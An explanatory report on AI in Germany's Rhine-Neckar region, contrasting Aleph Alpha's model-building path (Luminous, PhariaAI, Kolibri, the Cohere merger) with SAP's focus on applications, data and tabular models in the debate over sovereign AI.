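# Enterprise AI in Germany's Rhine-Neckar region: Aleph Alpha, SAP and the argument over sovereign AI

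## The region, its institutions and the meaning of sovereign AI

The Rhine-Neckar metropolitan region lies in south-western Germany, between Frankfurt and Stuttgart, where the Neckar flows into the Rhine. About 2.4 million people live there. Its largest cities are Mannheim, Ludwigshafen and Heidelberg, and it covers parts of the states of Baden-Württemberg, Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate. Its main industries are cars, chemicals, machinery, biotechnology and software.

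The Rhine-Neckar region matters in German debates about artificial intelligence chiefly because of two companies. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, develops large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. Many in Germany once saw the company as the country's answer to OpenAI. SAP, in Walldorf, makes the software that companies use to run their finance, purchasing, production and staffing. The two represent different views on sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state or organisation can run, control and keep using without depending on a foreign company or government. The dispute is over which kinds of control this requires. Aleph Alpha represents the view that Germany needs its own model developer, and SAP the view that it needs strong applications and control over data.

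ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, studies among other things how German firms use AI. Metropolregion Rhein-Neckar (2020), the region's promotional body, listed the Ludwigshafen chemicals group BASF among the large local companies already using AI, along with SAP, ABB, Roche and Freudenberg. Heidelberg has a concentration of life-science institutes, including the German Cancer Research Center and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, and a good deal of the AI research nearby is in medicine.

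No single government is responsible for the whole region. The three states signed a treaty on joint regional development in 2005. According to Metropolregion Rhein-Neckar's annual report for 2024, three bodies under one roof in Mannheim now share the work: a planning association with an assembly of 101 members, a civic association with about 750 members, and a development company. Their money comes from levies from towns and districts, contributions from members and companies, and project grants. Large sums for research or technology have to come from the state governments, the federal government or private donors. Since Heidelberg, Mannheim and Walldorf are all in Baden-Württemberg, the state government in Stuttgart matters most for AI.

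### Universities and public programmes

Higher education is the region's strongest asset on paper. The region has 22 universities and colleges with about 90,000 students. *Krisenfest und zukunftsbereit* (Hünnemeyer, Kempermann and colleagues, 2025), a study for the local chambers of commerce, compares Germany's metropolitan regions and gives Rhine-Neckar 1.00, the top score, for its universities and colleges.

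The clearest case of a working AI centre is the CZS Heidelberg Center for Model-Based AI. The Carl Zeiss Foundation, a private science funder, is paying five million euros over six years for it, according to Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *New centre for model-based artificial intelligence*. Eleven researchers from mathematics, computer science, physics and medicine combine mathematical models with neural networks, so that a network starts from existing knowledge instead of learning everything from data. They also want their methods to indicate how certain each result is, which matters in their first field of application, cancer research. The funding comes to a little over 800,000 euros a year, which is enough to fund a respectable research group but far too little to train a large language model that could compete with the leading ones, and the centre does not aim to train one.

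Baden-Württemberg has also paid for individual posts. Ulm University's *Future-oriented research on "explainable artificial intelligence"* reports that the science ministry gave six million euros for junior professorships at seven universities, including Heidelberg and Mannheim, under a state programme for ten new AI professorships. Ulm's post received 600,000 euros over four years and was due to start in the winter of 2019/20, according to idw, a German science news service. The University of Mannheim's *Open Position* advertised a junior professorship in AI methods for analysing and managing business processes, a subject very close to SAP's work.

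Other university initiatives focus more on using AI on campus than on researching it. Heidelberg University's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Use of AI* lists an advisory AI Board founded in 2024, a master's programme in the mathematics of machine learning, and YoKI, a platform that lets students and staff choose between several open-source language models. By August 2025 the university had appointed a Chief AI Officer, whom it introduced in *Interview on digitalization* (2025). Mannheim has a team that coordinates AI activities and supports staff and students.

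Some of the region's AI initiatives are still only plans. The Medizinische Fakultät Heidelberg's *W3-Professur für „Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin“* is an advertisement for a full professor to set up and run an institute for AI in medicine, and is evidence only of intent. The alliance of the Heidelberg and Mannheim university hospitals, which could bring together enough patient data to be useful for medical AI, had only recently been agreed in August 2025. MLP, a financial company from the region, counted that decision among the region's achievements. The region's development concept for European Union funds names health and AI as priority themes, but its targets are still to be set.

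Companies in the region get some help with AI, but not much. In June 2020 the planning association and the University of Mannheim opened the KI Lab Rhein-Neckar, which advises small and medium-sized firms on what AI is and whether they could use it. The lab was to offer coaching, training and regular meetings, with start-up funding from the state economics ministry, according to Metropolregion Rhein-Neckar's *KI Lab Rhein-Neckar eröffnet* (2020), which gives no budget or target number of firms. RTF.1's *1,4 Millionen Euro für KI-Standorte* reports that the ministry later gave the AI centres in Karlsruhe and Villingen-Schwenningen a combined 1.4 million euros over three years, or roughly 230,000 a year each. If the Rhine-Neckar lab had a similar budget, it could employ a handful of advisers.

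The development company's AI activities in 2024 were similar in scale. A regional training network held a one-day "Promptathon" at SAP in Walldorf, where teams from different firms practised writing instructions for AI tools. An AI project from the University of Mannheim won the top prize of 3,000 euros at a separate education hackathon. Start-ups can also get support, though little of it is specific to AI. The Digital Hub Rhein-Neckar serves life-science and health companies, and the city of Mannheim advised 220 founders and young firms of every kind in 2025, according to Stadt Mannheim's *Jahresbericht der Wirtschaftsförderung*.

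### The AI park in Heilbronn

Rhine-Neckar sought the state's largest AI project, but it went elsewhere. In September 2020 some thirty companies, universities, towns and institutes from the region told the state's premier, Winfried Kretschmann, that it was the ideal place for the planned "Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence", now known as IPAI. The signatories included SAP, BASF, ZEW and both universities, but not Aleph Alpha, which was then a very young company.

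The state opened a competition that December, offering up to 50 million euros. The main condition, according to Wirtschaft Digital BW's *Competitive tendering procedure*, was that the operator contribute at least as much of its own money. In *Entscheidung im Wettbewerbsverfahren „Innovationspark KI“*, a motion in the state parliament, Weirauch, Fulst-Blei and colleagues (2021) asked how the choice was made. The economics ministry named four bidders in its reply: Freiburg, Heilbronn, a group around Stuttgart and Karlsruhe, and Ulm with Aalen. Rhine-Neckar did not enter, but its regional organisation and the universities of Heidelberg and Mannheim backed Heilbronn's bid, and the jury counted SAP among the companies that gave that bid international weight.

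Heilbronn won in July 2021. The jury liked its single campus because one site seemed more likely than a network of six to attract international attention and allow quick decisions. It gave special weight to Heilbronn's share of the funding, which came entirely from private sources and was available from the start, while rivals relied largely on public loans and guarantees.

Heilbronn lies about 50 kilometres south-east of Heidelberg and belongs to a different planning region. The Schwarz Group, the retailer behind Lidl and Kaufland, has its headquarters next door in Neckarsulm, and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, named after the group's owner, continues to fund AI research in Heilbronn. It funds a centre for AI chip design, described in Fraunhofer's *AI Chip Design From Heilbronn* (2026), and supports connAIx, a research and graduate school for applied AI that the state founded in January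 2026. The universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen run connAIx with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The universities of Heidelberg and Mannheim are not among the institutions running it. By October 2026 two of its three founding directors were in place, according to idw's *Philipp Rothemund wird Gründungsdirektor des neuen KI-Forschungszentrums connAIx* (2026).

In Heilbronn, too, what has been built differs from what has been announced. About three billion euros of investment was planned when Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Kretschmann launched the 30-hectare campus in October 2025, the news agency dpa reported in *Heilbronn to become a centre for artificial intelligence* (2025). The original bid was for some 28,000 square metres of usable space by 2025, but in July 2026 Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Top-Job in Heilbronn* (2026) still carried a picture of a building site. Identifiable public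 money includes a ten-million-euro state grant for a start-up centre there, which Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Land investiert 10,3 Millionen Euro am IPAI* reports. The grant is twice what the Heidelberg centre for model-based AI will receive in six years.

### Whether Rhine-Neckar is an AI cluster

Local promoters like to call the region a network or an ecosystem. Economists use the term "cluster" fairly precisely, to mean firms and institutions in one field that gain from being near each other because people move between them, new companies grow out of old ones, and they buy from and invest in one another. A software company, a model developer and two good universities within half an hour's drive could form a cluster, but being close doesn't guarantee any of these links.

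Evidence of shared staff is thin and mostly concerns academics. The spokesman of the Heidelberg centre for model-based AI, Jürgen Hesser, works at the Medical Faculty Mannheim, but that faculty is part of Heidelberg University. Professors from Mannheim helped to launch the KI Lab. Practitioners and academics meet at the Rhein-Neckar AI & Data Hub, an informal discussion group. In one documented move out of the region, Kevin Bauer, a junior professor in Mannheim until the end of 2024, took a chair in Frankfurt funded by Hesse's state AI centre, as *New hessian.AI professorship for artificial intelligence at Goethe University* reports. One departure is not evidence of an exodus, but it does show that Frankfurt competes for the same people.

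Spin-offs are harder to judge, because the published figures don't separate AI from other fields. Hünnemeyer and colleagues gave the region 0.63 for new high-technology companies and 0.35 for patent applications, on a scale where the leading regions, Munich and Stuttgart respectively, scored 1.00. High-technology foundings and the density of digital start-ups had both fallen slightly. Two thirds of the firms in their survey innovated only sporadically. Spending on research and development, however, was slightly above the average for metropolitan regions. By these measures, the region produces rather little for a fair amount of research spending, though they would miss an AI product that SAP develops in-house and never patents.

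The organisers of the Promptathon at SAP named Teampilot and the American-made ChatGPT as tools, but did not mention Aleph Alpha, which is twenty minutes away. This is a small sign that Aleph Alpha may have few local customers. However, companies rarely publish lists of suppliers, so there may be more local trade than outsiders can see.

Investment is the best evidence of a real tie, and it points partly to Heilbronn. SAP took part in Aleph Alpha's large 2023 funding round, but the Schwarz Group was one of the round's leaders, and *Heilbronn Seeks to Become Europe's Biggest AI Ecosystem*, published by the federal trade promotion agency GTAI, describes a partnership between Aleph Alpha and the IPAI. In September 2026 Aleph Alpha's next owner, Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for companies and governments, announced an agreement to combine the two businesses, with headquarters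 in Berlin and Toronto (Cohere, 2026).

Calling Rhine-Neckar an AI "cluster" on its own overstates the case. The region has a very large software company, strong universities and industrial users, but few documented links between them in AI. The term would fit better if the region included Heilbronn, where SAP, Aleph Alpha and both universities have all had some part in the AI park. But much of the money, and many of the decisions about where it goes, would then be in Heilbronn.

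### Four meanings of "sovereign"

Much of the disagreement between the two companies' supporters comes from using "sovereign" to mean several things. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) lists what countries outside the United States and China pursue under the heading of sovereign AI: local companies with powerful models, local infrastructure, control over data, and agreement with national priorities. For the German argument, it helps to divide the concept slightly differently, into four tests.

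- **A domestically built model.** People in Germany trained the model and know how to train the next one.
- **Domestic computing.** The machines that run it stand in Germany.
- **Data under domestic law.** Only German and European authorities can compel anyone to hand over what users type in and what the system stores.
- **Domestic ownership.** The company that supplies and updates the product has German owners, who decide about its future.

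A ministry in Berlin that wants an AI assistant to search and summarize confidential files has at least three ways to get one.

| What the ministry buys | Built in Germany | Computing in Germany | Data only under German and European law | German owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign open-weight model on the ministry's own servers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A German company's model in an American cloud company's data centre near Frankfurt | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes for the model, no for the cloud |
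| A German-built model on the ministry's own servers, after a foreign company has bought the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first arrangement looks the least German but may protect the files best. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so the files need never leave the building, and the foreign developer cannot switch off a copy that the ministry already has. However, the ministry has no say over the next version.

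Data stored in Germany can still be subject to American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, even when the data are stored abroad. Using a German AI model does not remove this risk. Encryption and separate operating companies can reduce it, but how far they do so is a legal question.

In the third case, the assistant works as before immediately after the sale, and the files are just as safe. The effects come later, when the new owners decide whether to keep improving the German product, what to charge for it and where its engineers will work.

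None of the three arrangements frees the ministry from dependence on foreign chips. The political scientist Anton Leicht, whom Goldman cites, points out that access to computing power depends largely on supply chains under American and Chinese control, and this applies to a server room in Berlin too. A ministry worried mainly about leaks could reasonably choose the first arrangement, but one that fears losing the ability to build such systems at all would have to pay for a German developer and would care a good deal about who owns it.

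## The case for a German model developer: Aleph Alpha

Supporters of a German model developer worry more about who will build the next model than about the one a ministry runs today. Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's chief executive, sees the ability to build as the starting point for sovereignty. He argued in a dpa report, Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026), that Germany stays free to make its own decisions by being able to develop the technology itself, and that customers do so by controlling how they use it. No foreign government could simply order a German supplier to stop serving German customers.

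Another argument for a German developer is bargaining power. Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association says that whoever controls the foundation models, the general models that other products are built on, "controls a central part of future digital value creation". He was speaking for a rival German model, Soofi S, in Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*, but the point applies equally to Aleph Alpha. Firms that rent American models have to accept the provider's prices unless they can credibly threaten to leave. A domestic model that is good enough for the job lets them make that threat, even if they never switch.

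Jonas Andrulis, who co-founded Aleph Alpha and led it until 2025, put more weight on auditability. An authority that must defend a decision in court needs to know what a model was trained on and what its answer is based on. In Aleph Alpha's 2024 announcement of its PhariaAI platform, he promised that development and deployment would be "transparent, auditable, and fully compliant with organizational standards". His co-founder, Samuel Weinbach, bases his case on language. The company tailored its newest model to German-speaking users so that it could reason in German.

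The federal government partly agrees. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, predicted that Aleph Alpha's combination with Canada's Cohere would create "a global AI champion", and Berlin plans to be an anchor customer of the combined company. But the deal ends German control of Aleph Alpha.

Bargaining power and secure supply require a developer that keeps producing competitive models, while auditability requires openness, which does not depend on whether the developer is German. Aleph Alpha's record is mixed on both competitiveness and openness.

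### Luminous and the first public customers

Andrulis and Weinbach founded the company in Heidelberg in 2019. It released its first major model, Luminous, in April 2022, and that September it opened a data centre in Bavaria with 512 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to the company's timeline. The largest version of Luminous had 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. In a performance report, Aleph Alpha compared this version on 16 standard tasks with models of about 175 billion parameters from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience research project, and found its average accuracy competitive. That was a creditable result for a small company, even though it ran the tests itself. But the OpenAI model in the comparison, GPT-3, dated from 2020, and its successor GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

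Aleph Alpha told investors that it was committed to sharing innovation through open source, but its Luminous model was not very open. Although a function introduced in April 2023 to explain the model's answers addressed part of the audit problem, outsiders still could not inspect the model. Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, recalled finding plenty of documentation for Luminous but no model.

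Public bodies were early customers. In October 2022 the company launched Lumi, a chatbot for the city of Heidelberg, which it called the first generative AI chatbot in the public sector. Baden-Württemberg then tested F13, an assistant that helps civil servants summarise documents and draft texts. After more than a year and a half of trials, the state planned to introduce it widely in mid-August 2024, according to a press report quoted in Aleph Alpha's *Get in touch with our Press Team*. This suggests that officials found F13 useful, though it doesn't show how many of them use it or how it compares with competing tools. Aleph Alpha's contracts with Baden-Württemberg and the federal digital ministry were also a major attraction for Cohere, a person familiar with Cohere's plans told reporters, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*.

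### The 2023 funding round

In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced that it had raised more than 500 million dollars from a group that included the Schwarz Group, Bosch Ventures, SAP and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The headline made it look like one of Europe's best-funded AI companies. The breakdown was less impressive. By the company's own account, in The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha unveils new AI stack Pharia AI*, the total was 470 million euros:

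| Part of the round | Million euros | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | 110 | 23% |
| Research financing for a new subsidiary, Aleph Alpha Research | 300 | 64% |
| Order commitments | 60 | 13% |

Only the equity was money that investors paid for a stake in the company. The research financing may have been the most useful part for a model developer, but it went to a subsidiary for a particular purpose. The 60 million in orders was future business that the company still had to spend money to deliver. Aleph Alpha was therefore free to spend much less than the headline figure. Its French rival Mistral later reached a valuation of nearly 12 billion euros, while Aleph Alpha's stalled.

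Andrulis saw the structure as a strength. He said in 2024 that some potential investors had wanted the company to share less technology or restrict customers' choice of chips, and that Aleph Alpha was the only European start-up free of such strategic conditions. He lost control of the company to an investor within about a year.

### The 2024 pivot

The change began in August 2024, when the company launched PhariaAI, software for building and running AI applications. In September Andrulis said that having a European language model was no longer a sufficient business. Dingemanse quotes him as saying, "It doesn't justify the investment." Aleph Alpha would now sell what it called an operating system for generative AI, and customers could plug in models from other developers.

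According to Aleph Alpha's documentation, PhariaData and PhariaSearch take in collections of files and search them, PhariaEngine runs the customer's own AI programs, and PhariaAssistant is the chat window that employees see. A ministry could load its regulations, let officials ask questions about them and later replace the language model without rebuilding the rest. This approach is close to SAP's view that the value lies in applications and data.

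Aleph Alpha stopped trying to match the largest general-purpose models, and by early 2025 it had marked Luminous as deprecated, meaning customers should no longer build on it. The company still trained its own models, and PhariaAI came with two new ones of seven billion parameters each, a tenth the size of the largest Luminous. *Introducing Pharia-1-LLM* describes them as tuned for short answers and for German, French and Spanish, and as performing on par with leading open models of their size. Anyone could download them, but only for non-commercial research and teaching. Yasser Jadidi, the chief research officer, told The Decoder that efficiency and specialisation mattered more than size, though the company did not rule out larger models later.

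There are three competing explanations for the pivot. The first is the cost of computing. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each much faster than the 512 older ones in Bavaria. Aleph Alpha could not plausibly have closed that gap in computing power for long with 300 million euros in research money.

Cheap open-weight models explain more of the timing. Meta gave Llama away, so a German bank that wanted a private model on its own servers no longer needed to buy one from Aleph Alpha. Suppliers could then charge much less for the model alone, but there was still plenty of work in connecting it to the bank's files and controlling access. Andrulis's remark and the decision to support other developers' models fit this explanation well.

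Weak sales probably played a part too, but it is harder to separate cause from effect, because a company will sell less of its main product when there is a free substitute. The Decoder also blames governments for ignoring early calls for a European alternative and acting only years later, when American companies had divided up the market. This criticism is partly fair, although Heidelberg and Baden-Württemberg were both working with Aleph Alpha by early 2023. The company had too few public customers to pay for a model that could compete with Meta's.

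### The founder leaves

The Schwarz Group, which already held around 20 per cent, gained more and more influence over strategy and staff. In August 2025 Reto Spörri, who had run Lidl's online business, joined Andrulis as co-chief executive. Andrulis gave up the post in October. Aleph Alpha announced that he would become chairman of the board and go on supporting the team "with full energy", whereas The Decoder reports that he was offered a seat on an advisory board. Scheer, who had been chief growth officer and had earlier worked at the consultancy Accenture, became the second co-chief executive in January 2026.

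Early in 2026, Aleph Alpha cut about 50 jobs, and Andrulis told the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, "I'm out." The paper reported that the company had pushed him out. He would not comment on the new management or on Schwarz, and soon announced another AI start-up with the consultancy Roland Berger. In April, Aleph Alpha and Cohere announced a plan to combine, with about 500 million euros in financing from Schwarz companies, according to Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026).

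### Doing without a tokenizer

Throughout this period, the researchers kept working on tokenization, a problem that matters a good deal for German. Before most language models process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed list drawn up before training. If the list comes mainly from English text, common English words stay whole while a German compound such as *Krankenversicherungsbeitrag* (health insurance contribution) breaks into many fragments. The model then needs more steps to process the same content, which costs money, and it has to work out the meaning from the fragments. The same happens with technical jargon and smaller languages, and the list is difficult to change after training.

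T-Free, which Björn Deiseroth, Weinbach and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the tokenizer's fixed list with overlapping groups of three characters. *Haus* and *Hauses* share several of these groups, so the model starts with similar representations of the two words, whereas a conventional tokenizer may give them unrelated entries. A later design also works without a fixed list. A small network reads the characters of each word and compresses them into one unit, a large network processes these units, and another small network spells out the next word. Aleph Alpha's *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft* describes three models with this design. Their large network came from Llama 3.1, a model made by the American company Meta.

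The company presented the work with the American chipmaker AMD at Davos in January 2025. It claimed a 70 per cent reduction in training costs and carbon emissions compared with alternatives, a figure that heise online's *Aleph Alpha* repeats from the press release. The release also promised a new generation of tokenizer-free Pharia models. The saving remains a claim, however, and the company's next big model, its flagship, uses an ordinary tokenizer with 128,000 entries. The research may still have worked, since a method can do well in small models and be risky or awkward to use in a large one.

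### Kolibri

Aleph Alpha released that flagship, Kolibri (German for "hummingbird"), on 3 October 2026, the Day of German Unity. The company trained the open-weight model for German and English from scratch in Germany and Finland, and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026) reports that the main training run took 21 days on 768 Nvidia B200 chips and covered 20 trillion tokens, 21.3 per cent of them German. Further stages brought the total to nearly 24 trillion.

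The main run used 768 chips for 21 days, or about 387,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of four euros per chip-hour, it would have cost roughly 1.5 million euros. The additional costs of salaries, data, failed experiments and the later stages were probably far higher, but a company with Aleph Alpha's funding could easily afford a run of this size.

The low cost comes largely from the mixture-of-experts design. Kolibri has 50 layers, each with 384 small networks known as experts. For every token, a router in the layer picks the six experts that score highest, and one further expert always takes part. So the model has 78.1 billion parameters but uses only 3.46 billion of them for any one token:

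3.46 ÷ 78.1 ≈ 4.4%

The amount of calculation per token is therefore close to that of a model with 3.5 billion parameters. Memory is another matter. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so the whole model has to be ready. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights take up

78.1 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 156 gigabytes.

Aleph Alpha also supplies an 8-bit version, which halves this to about 78 gigabytes. It runs on a single B200, B300 or H200 chip, or on two H100s, according to Le Fil IA's *Aleph Alpha lance Kolibri, un modèle MoE anglais-allemand en poids ouverts* (2026). A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which would leave almost no room for users' input.

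This suits on-premises use fairly well. A ministry or a car supplier buys the memory once, and each answer then takes little computing, so one server can handle a fair number of users. It suits a handful of users less well, because they need the same expensive chip to hold a model that mostly sits idle.

Kolibri's other attraction is its handling of long documents. Models normally store information about every earlier token in every layer, and with a long file this can take up more memory than an office server has to spare. In Kolibri, 40 of the 50 layers cover only the previous 512 tokens and the other ten cover the whole text, which cuts this storage to about a fifth at full length. The model accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens, or roughly 2,500 pages of German. However, it was trained on sequences of up to about 256,000 tokens, and the longer limit is an extension that customers would do well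 to test on their own files.

The tokenizer averages 4.90 bytes of German text per token, against 4.35 for OpenAI's GPT-5 tokenizer, so it needs 11.2 per cent fewer tokens for the same German document. In English, Kolibri does slightly worse, at 4.58 bytes against 4.67.

*Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the company used Google's Gemma 4 to rephrase English training text, the French company Mistral's NeMo to rephrase German text, and the Chinese model Qwen3-32B to label data for its quality filters. Aleph Alpha can keep using its copies of these models, but relying on foreign models to prepare its data, and on Nvidia to process it, makes the company less independent than the word "sovereign" implies.

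#### How good it is

Aleph Alpha ran the published benchmarks with its own test software and, where possible, at the highest reasoning setting. Kolibri scored 75.5 overall in English and 70.8 in German. It scored 96.9 on AIME 2025, which uses problems from an American school mathematics competition, 85.9 on the programming test LiveCodeBench v6, and 61.4 on BFCL v4, which tests whether a model uses outside tools correctly. The AIME score is the least informative because Kolibri's training data run to June 2026, long after the problems became public, and may well include them.

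The company also trained Kolibri not to answer when it lacks evidence. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the model avoided a wrong answer on 44 per cent of questions, compared with 14.8 per cent for its predecessor, Kolibri Origin. Despite this large improvement, officials who ask it for facts without supplying documents can still expect many errors.

Kumar, an IBM engineer with a friend on the team, reports that Kolibri beat every model of its size in both languages in Aleph Alpha's own comparison. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) is less favourable, stating that Kolibri is not the strongest open-weight reasoning model and that its selling points are German, compliance with European law and efficiency. That seems about right. VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* reports that Cohere's own open-weight model, Command A+, has 218 billion parameters.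 That is nearly three times as many as Kolibri has, so Command A+ needs correspondingly more memory.

The closest German rival is Soofi S, which a consortium of research institutes and start-ups released in July 2026. The figures below come from the model's technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), and The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026).

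| | Kolibri | Soofi S |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 78.1 billion | 31.6 billion |
| Active per token | 3.46 billion (4.4%) | 3.2 billion (10%) |
| Weights at 16 bits | about 156 GB | about 63 GB |
| Training text | nearly 24 trillion tokens | roughly 27 trillion tokens |
| Place of training | Germany and Finland | Munich |
| Released or promised | Weights and configuration files | Weights, training code and an account of all data sources |

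Soofi S beat every European sovereign model in its developers' comparison, which was done before Kolibri existed. Comparing its scores with Kolibri's would be misleading, because Soofi S was first released as a base model, without the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

Soofi S has the better claim to auditability. Aleph Alpha keeps the rights to its training code and methods. The Soofi consortium disclosed its training data, and outsiders soon found benchmark material in one of the datasets. The consortium documented the contamination in a revised report. The discovery was embarrassing, but supporters of auditable AI ask for exactly this kind of check, and customers cannot run it on Kolibri with only the weights.

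#### Did Aleph Alpha give up building models?

Aleph Alpha kept building models after 2024, although it is often said to have given up that year. It stopped competing on size and no longer relied on its own model as its main product. The Pharia-1 models came out with the new platform, tokenizer research followed, and two years later the company trained a model larger than Luminous. The bibliography of *I play of the cello* (2026), a study of multilingual models, lists more than sixty authors for Kolibri's technical report, including Deiseroth, who worked on T-Free. That is a serious research team for a company with about 200 specialists, and the strongest evidence that Germany still has people who can build a competitive model of moderate size. The *Aleph Alpha* page on the catalogue site LLM Reference already lists a Kolibri 1.1, dated 23 November 2026.

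Kolibri is still compatible with what Andrulis said about the business. Aleph Alpha gives the weights away and has to earn its money from the software and services around them, much as he proposed in 2024. Developing the next model will still take money, and after the combination with Cohere, a German company will no longer decide alone whether to fund it.

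## The case for applications, data and talent: SAP

Christian Klein, SAP's chief executive since 2019, argued in August 2026 that digital sovereignty depends on talent and control of data, and much less on new data centres, according to Dobler's *Digitale Souveränität* (2026). He had earlier told investors that Europe's car and chemical industries would not become competitive by building 20 data centres in France to compete with the American hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Cloud Wars quotes him as calling that idea "completely crazy". Energy is expensive in Europe, and Klein thinks it is too late anyway. "The hardware train has left," he said, according to Cloud Wars, when he argued against spending billions in public money on huge new sites.

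In a conversation with the head of the consultancy Capgemini, Klein defined sovereignty as choice and control over data, operations, technology and law, while staying connected to the world's best technology. By this definition, a ministry can buy American technology and still be sovereign, as long as it can see what the supplier does and can leave.

The argument is strongest for companies that compete with each other. If two German machine builders rent the same language model, neither gains an advantage from it. They differ in their order books, prices, supplier histories and internal rules, and much of this information is stored in SAP's enterprise resource planning (ERP) software. Stratechery's *An Interview with SAP CEO Christian Klein About Enterprise AI* likewise argues that SAP already holds its customers' most important data. When a better model appears, or a foreign supplier withdraws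 one, the company switches models and keeps everything else. Germany would then need several suppliers to choose from, but none of them would have to be German. Being able to switch would also give customers the bargaining power that Aleph Alpha's supporters expect from a German developer.

SAP's argument that value lies in applications is also a sales pitch, because SAP sells applications. Klein told dpa in September that relying only on the big language models would have made SAP interchangeable, according to trend.at's *SAP-Chef sieht historische Wachstumschance durch KI-Produkte* (2026).

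Models are also harder to swap than the argument assumes. SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, concedes that switching works for fairly generic uses but that tailoring a use to one model brings some lock-in (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*). SAP (2026) also named Mistral, OpenAI, Google's Gemini and Anthropic as the sources of the leading models on its platform, and only Mistral is European. Even a company that can change its language model in a week may need years to replace its ERP system, so it still depends heavily on SAP.

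SAP itself has relied on more than one supplier. In 2023 it invested in Aleph Alpha, Anthropic and Cohere. Aleph Alpha and Cohere agreed to combine in 2026.

### How SAP's AI handles a disputed invoice

Suppose a pump maker orders 1,000 valves at 10 euros each. The supplier delivers 950 but invoices it for 1,000 at 10.80 euros each. The ERP system blocks the payment, and a clerk wants to know why.

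The clerk types the question into Joule Work, the new interface to SAP's assistant, Joule. A language model interprets the question and passes the job to an agent, a program that can carry out several steps and use other software. The agent finds the order, the delivery record and the invoice using the SAP Knowledge Graph, which maps how the data in SAP's applications are related and, according to SAP (2026), covers more than seven million data fields.

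The agent reads these under the permissions that the company has already set, so a clerk who may not see the supplier's contract should not get at it through Joule. Then comes ordinary arithmetic:

- Value of the goods received: 950 × €10 = €9,500
- Amount invoiced: 1,000 × €10.80 = €10,800
- Difference: €1,300, of which €500 is for the 50 missing valves and €800 for the higher price

SAP leaves this kind of step to the fixed rules of its applications. Klein told customers in October that language models "only give you the most likely answer", whereas SAP's agents follow the same rules and leave the same audit trail as its applications (Taylor, 2026, *SAP Showcases the Autonomous Enterprise in Action*). The language model can still draft the letter to the supplier, and the agent can propose paying 9,500 euros and disputing the rest. The company decides how much the agent may do alone. For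 example, it might let agents settle differences below 50 euros and require a signature for anything larger.

Klein also says Joule "doesn't guess", which goes too far. Fixed rules can stop an agent from making a payment that the clerk could not make, and they ensure that the subtraction is correct. But a language model still interprets the question, and it may send the agent to last year's order from the same supplier. A clerk who approves 200 proposals a day will not catch every such mistake.

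Companies that want their own agents can build them in Joule Studio, choosing from more than 70 models. Agents from other suppliers can call on SAP's agents through a gateway that checks their access rights. SAP (2026) promises that it does not share customers' data with anyone to train or improve large language models. This addresses the most obvious worry, but the wording leaves open how SAP may use the data for its own models other than language models.

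### Why tables need a different model

The pump maker may also want to know whether the supplier is likely to give way. The best evidence is how earlier disputes ended, and companies keep that sort of information in tables, such as this invented one:

| Supplier | Price above order | Goods missing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | No | Supplier corrected the invoice |
| A | 0% | Yes | Supplier sent the rest |
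| B | 2% | No | Customer paid in full |
| A | 8% | Yes | ? |

Language models are poorly suited to this. They read text in sequence, and word order carries meaning, while the rows of a table can usually be shuffled without changing what it means. They also break a figure such as 10,800 into tokens as if it were a word. And a large company may have millions of past invoices, far more than fit into one request.

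For years the best tools for tabular data were programs such as XGBoost, which combine many small decision trees. Frank Hutter, a founder of the German company Prior Labs, explains in the summary of a conference talk, *The foundation model revolution for tabular data* (Hutter, 2026), that deep learning did not consistently beat them. But with these older tools, specialists often spend months preparing the data and tuning a new model for each task. A company might do this for its sales forecast but is unlikely to do it for disputes over valves.

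A foundation model for tables learns in advance, from a very large number of tables, how to predict missing values. The user then gives it past rows with their outcomes and a new row without one, and the model predicts the missing outcome without further training.

SAP released a model of this kind, SAP-RPT-1 (short for "relational pretrained transformer"), in November 2025. Its researchers had described their approach earlier that year under the name ConTextTab. Prior Labs had trained its own model, TabPFN, on artificial tables, which are easy to produce in any quantity, but a model can't learn from them what "supplier" or "payment terms" means. ConTextTab learned from real tables and converted column names and text entries into numbers that capture their meaning. It did best on a benchmark with many text entries and roughly matched the leading rivals on others. That is a useful strength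 in a model meant for business records, which are full of product names and comments.

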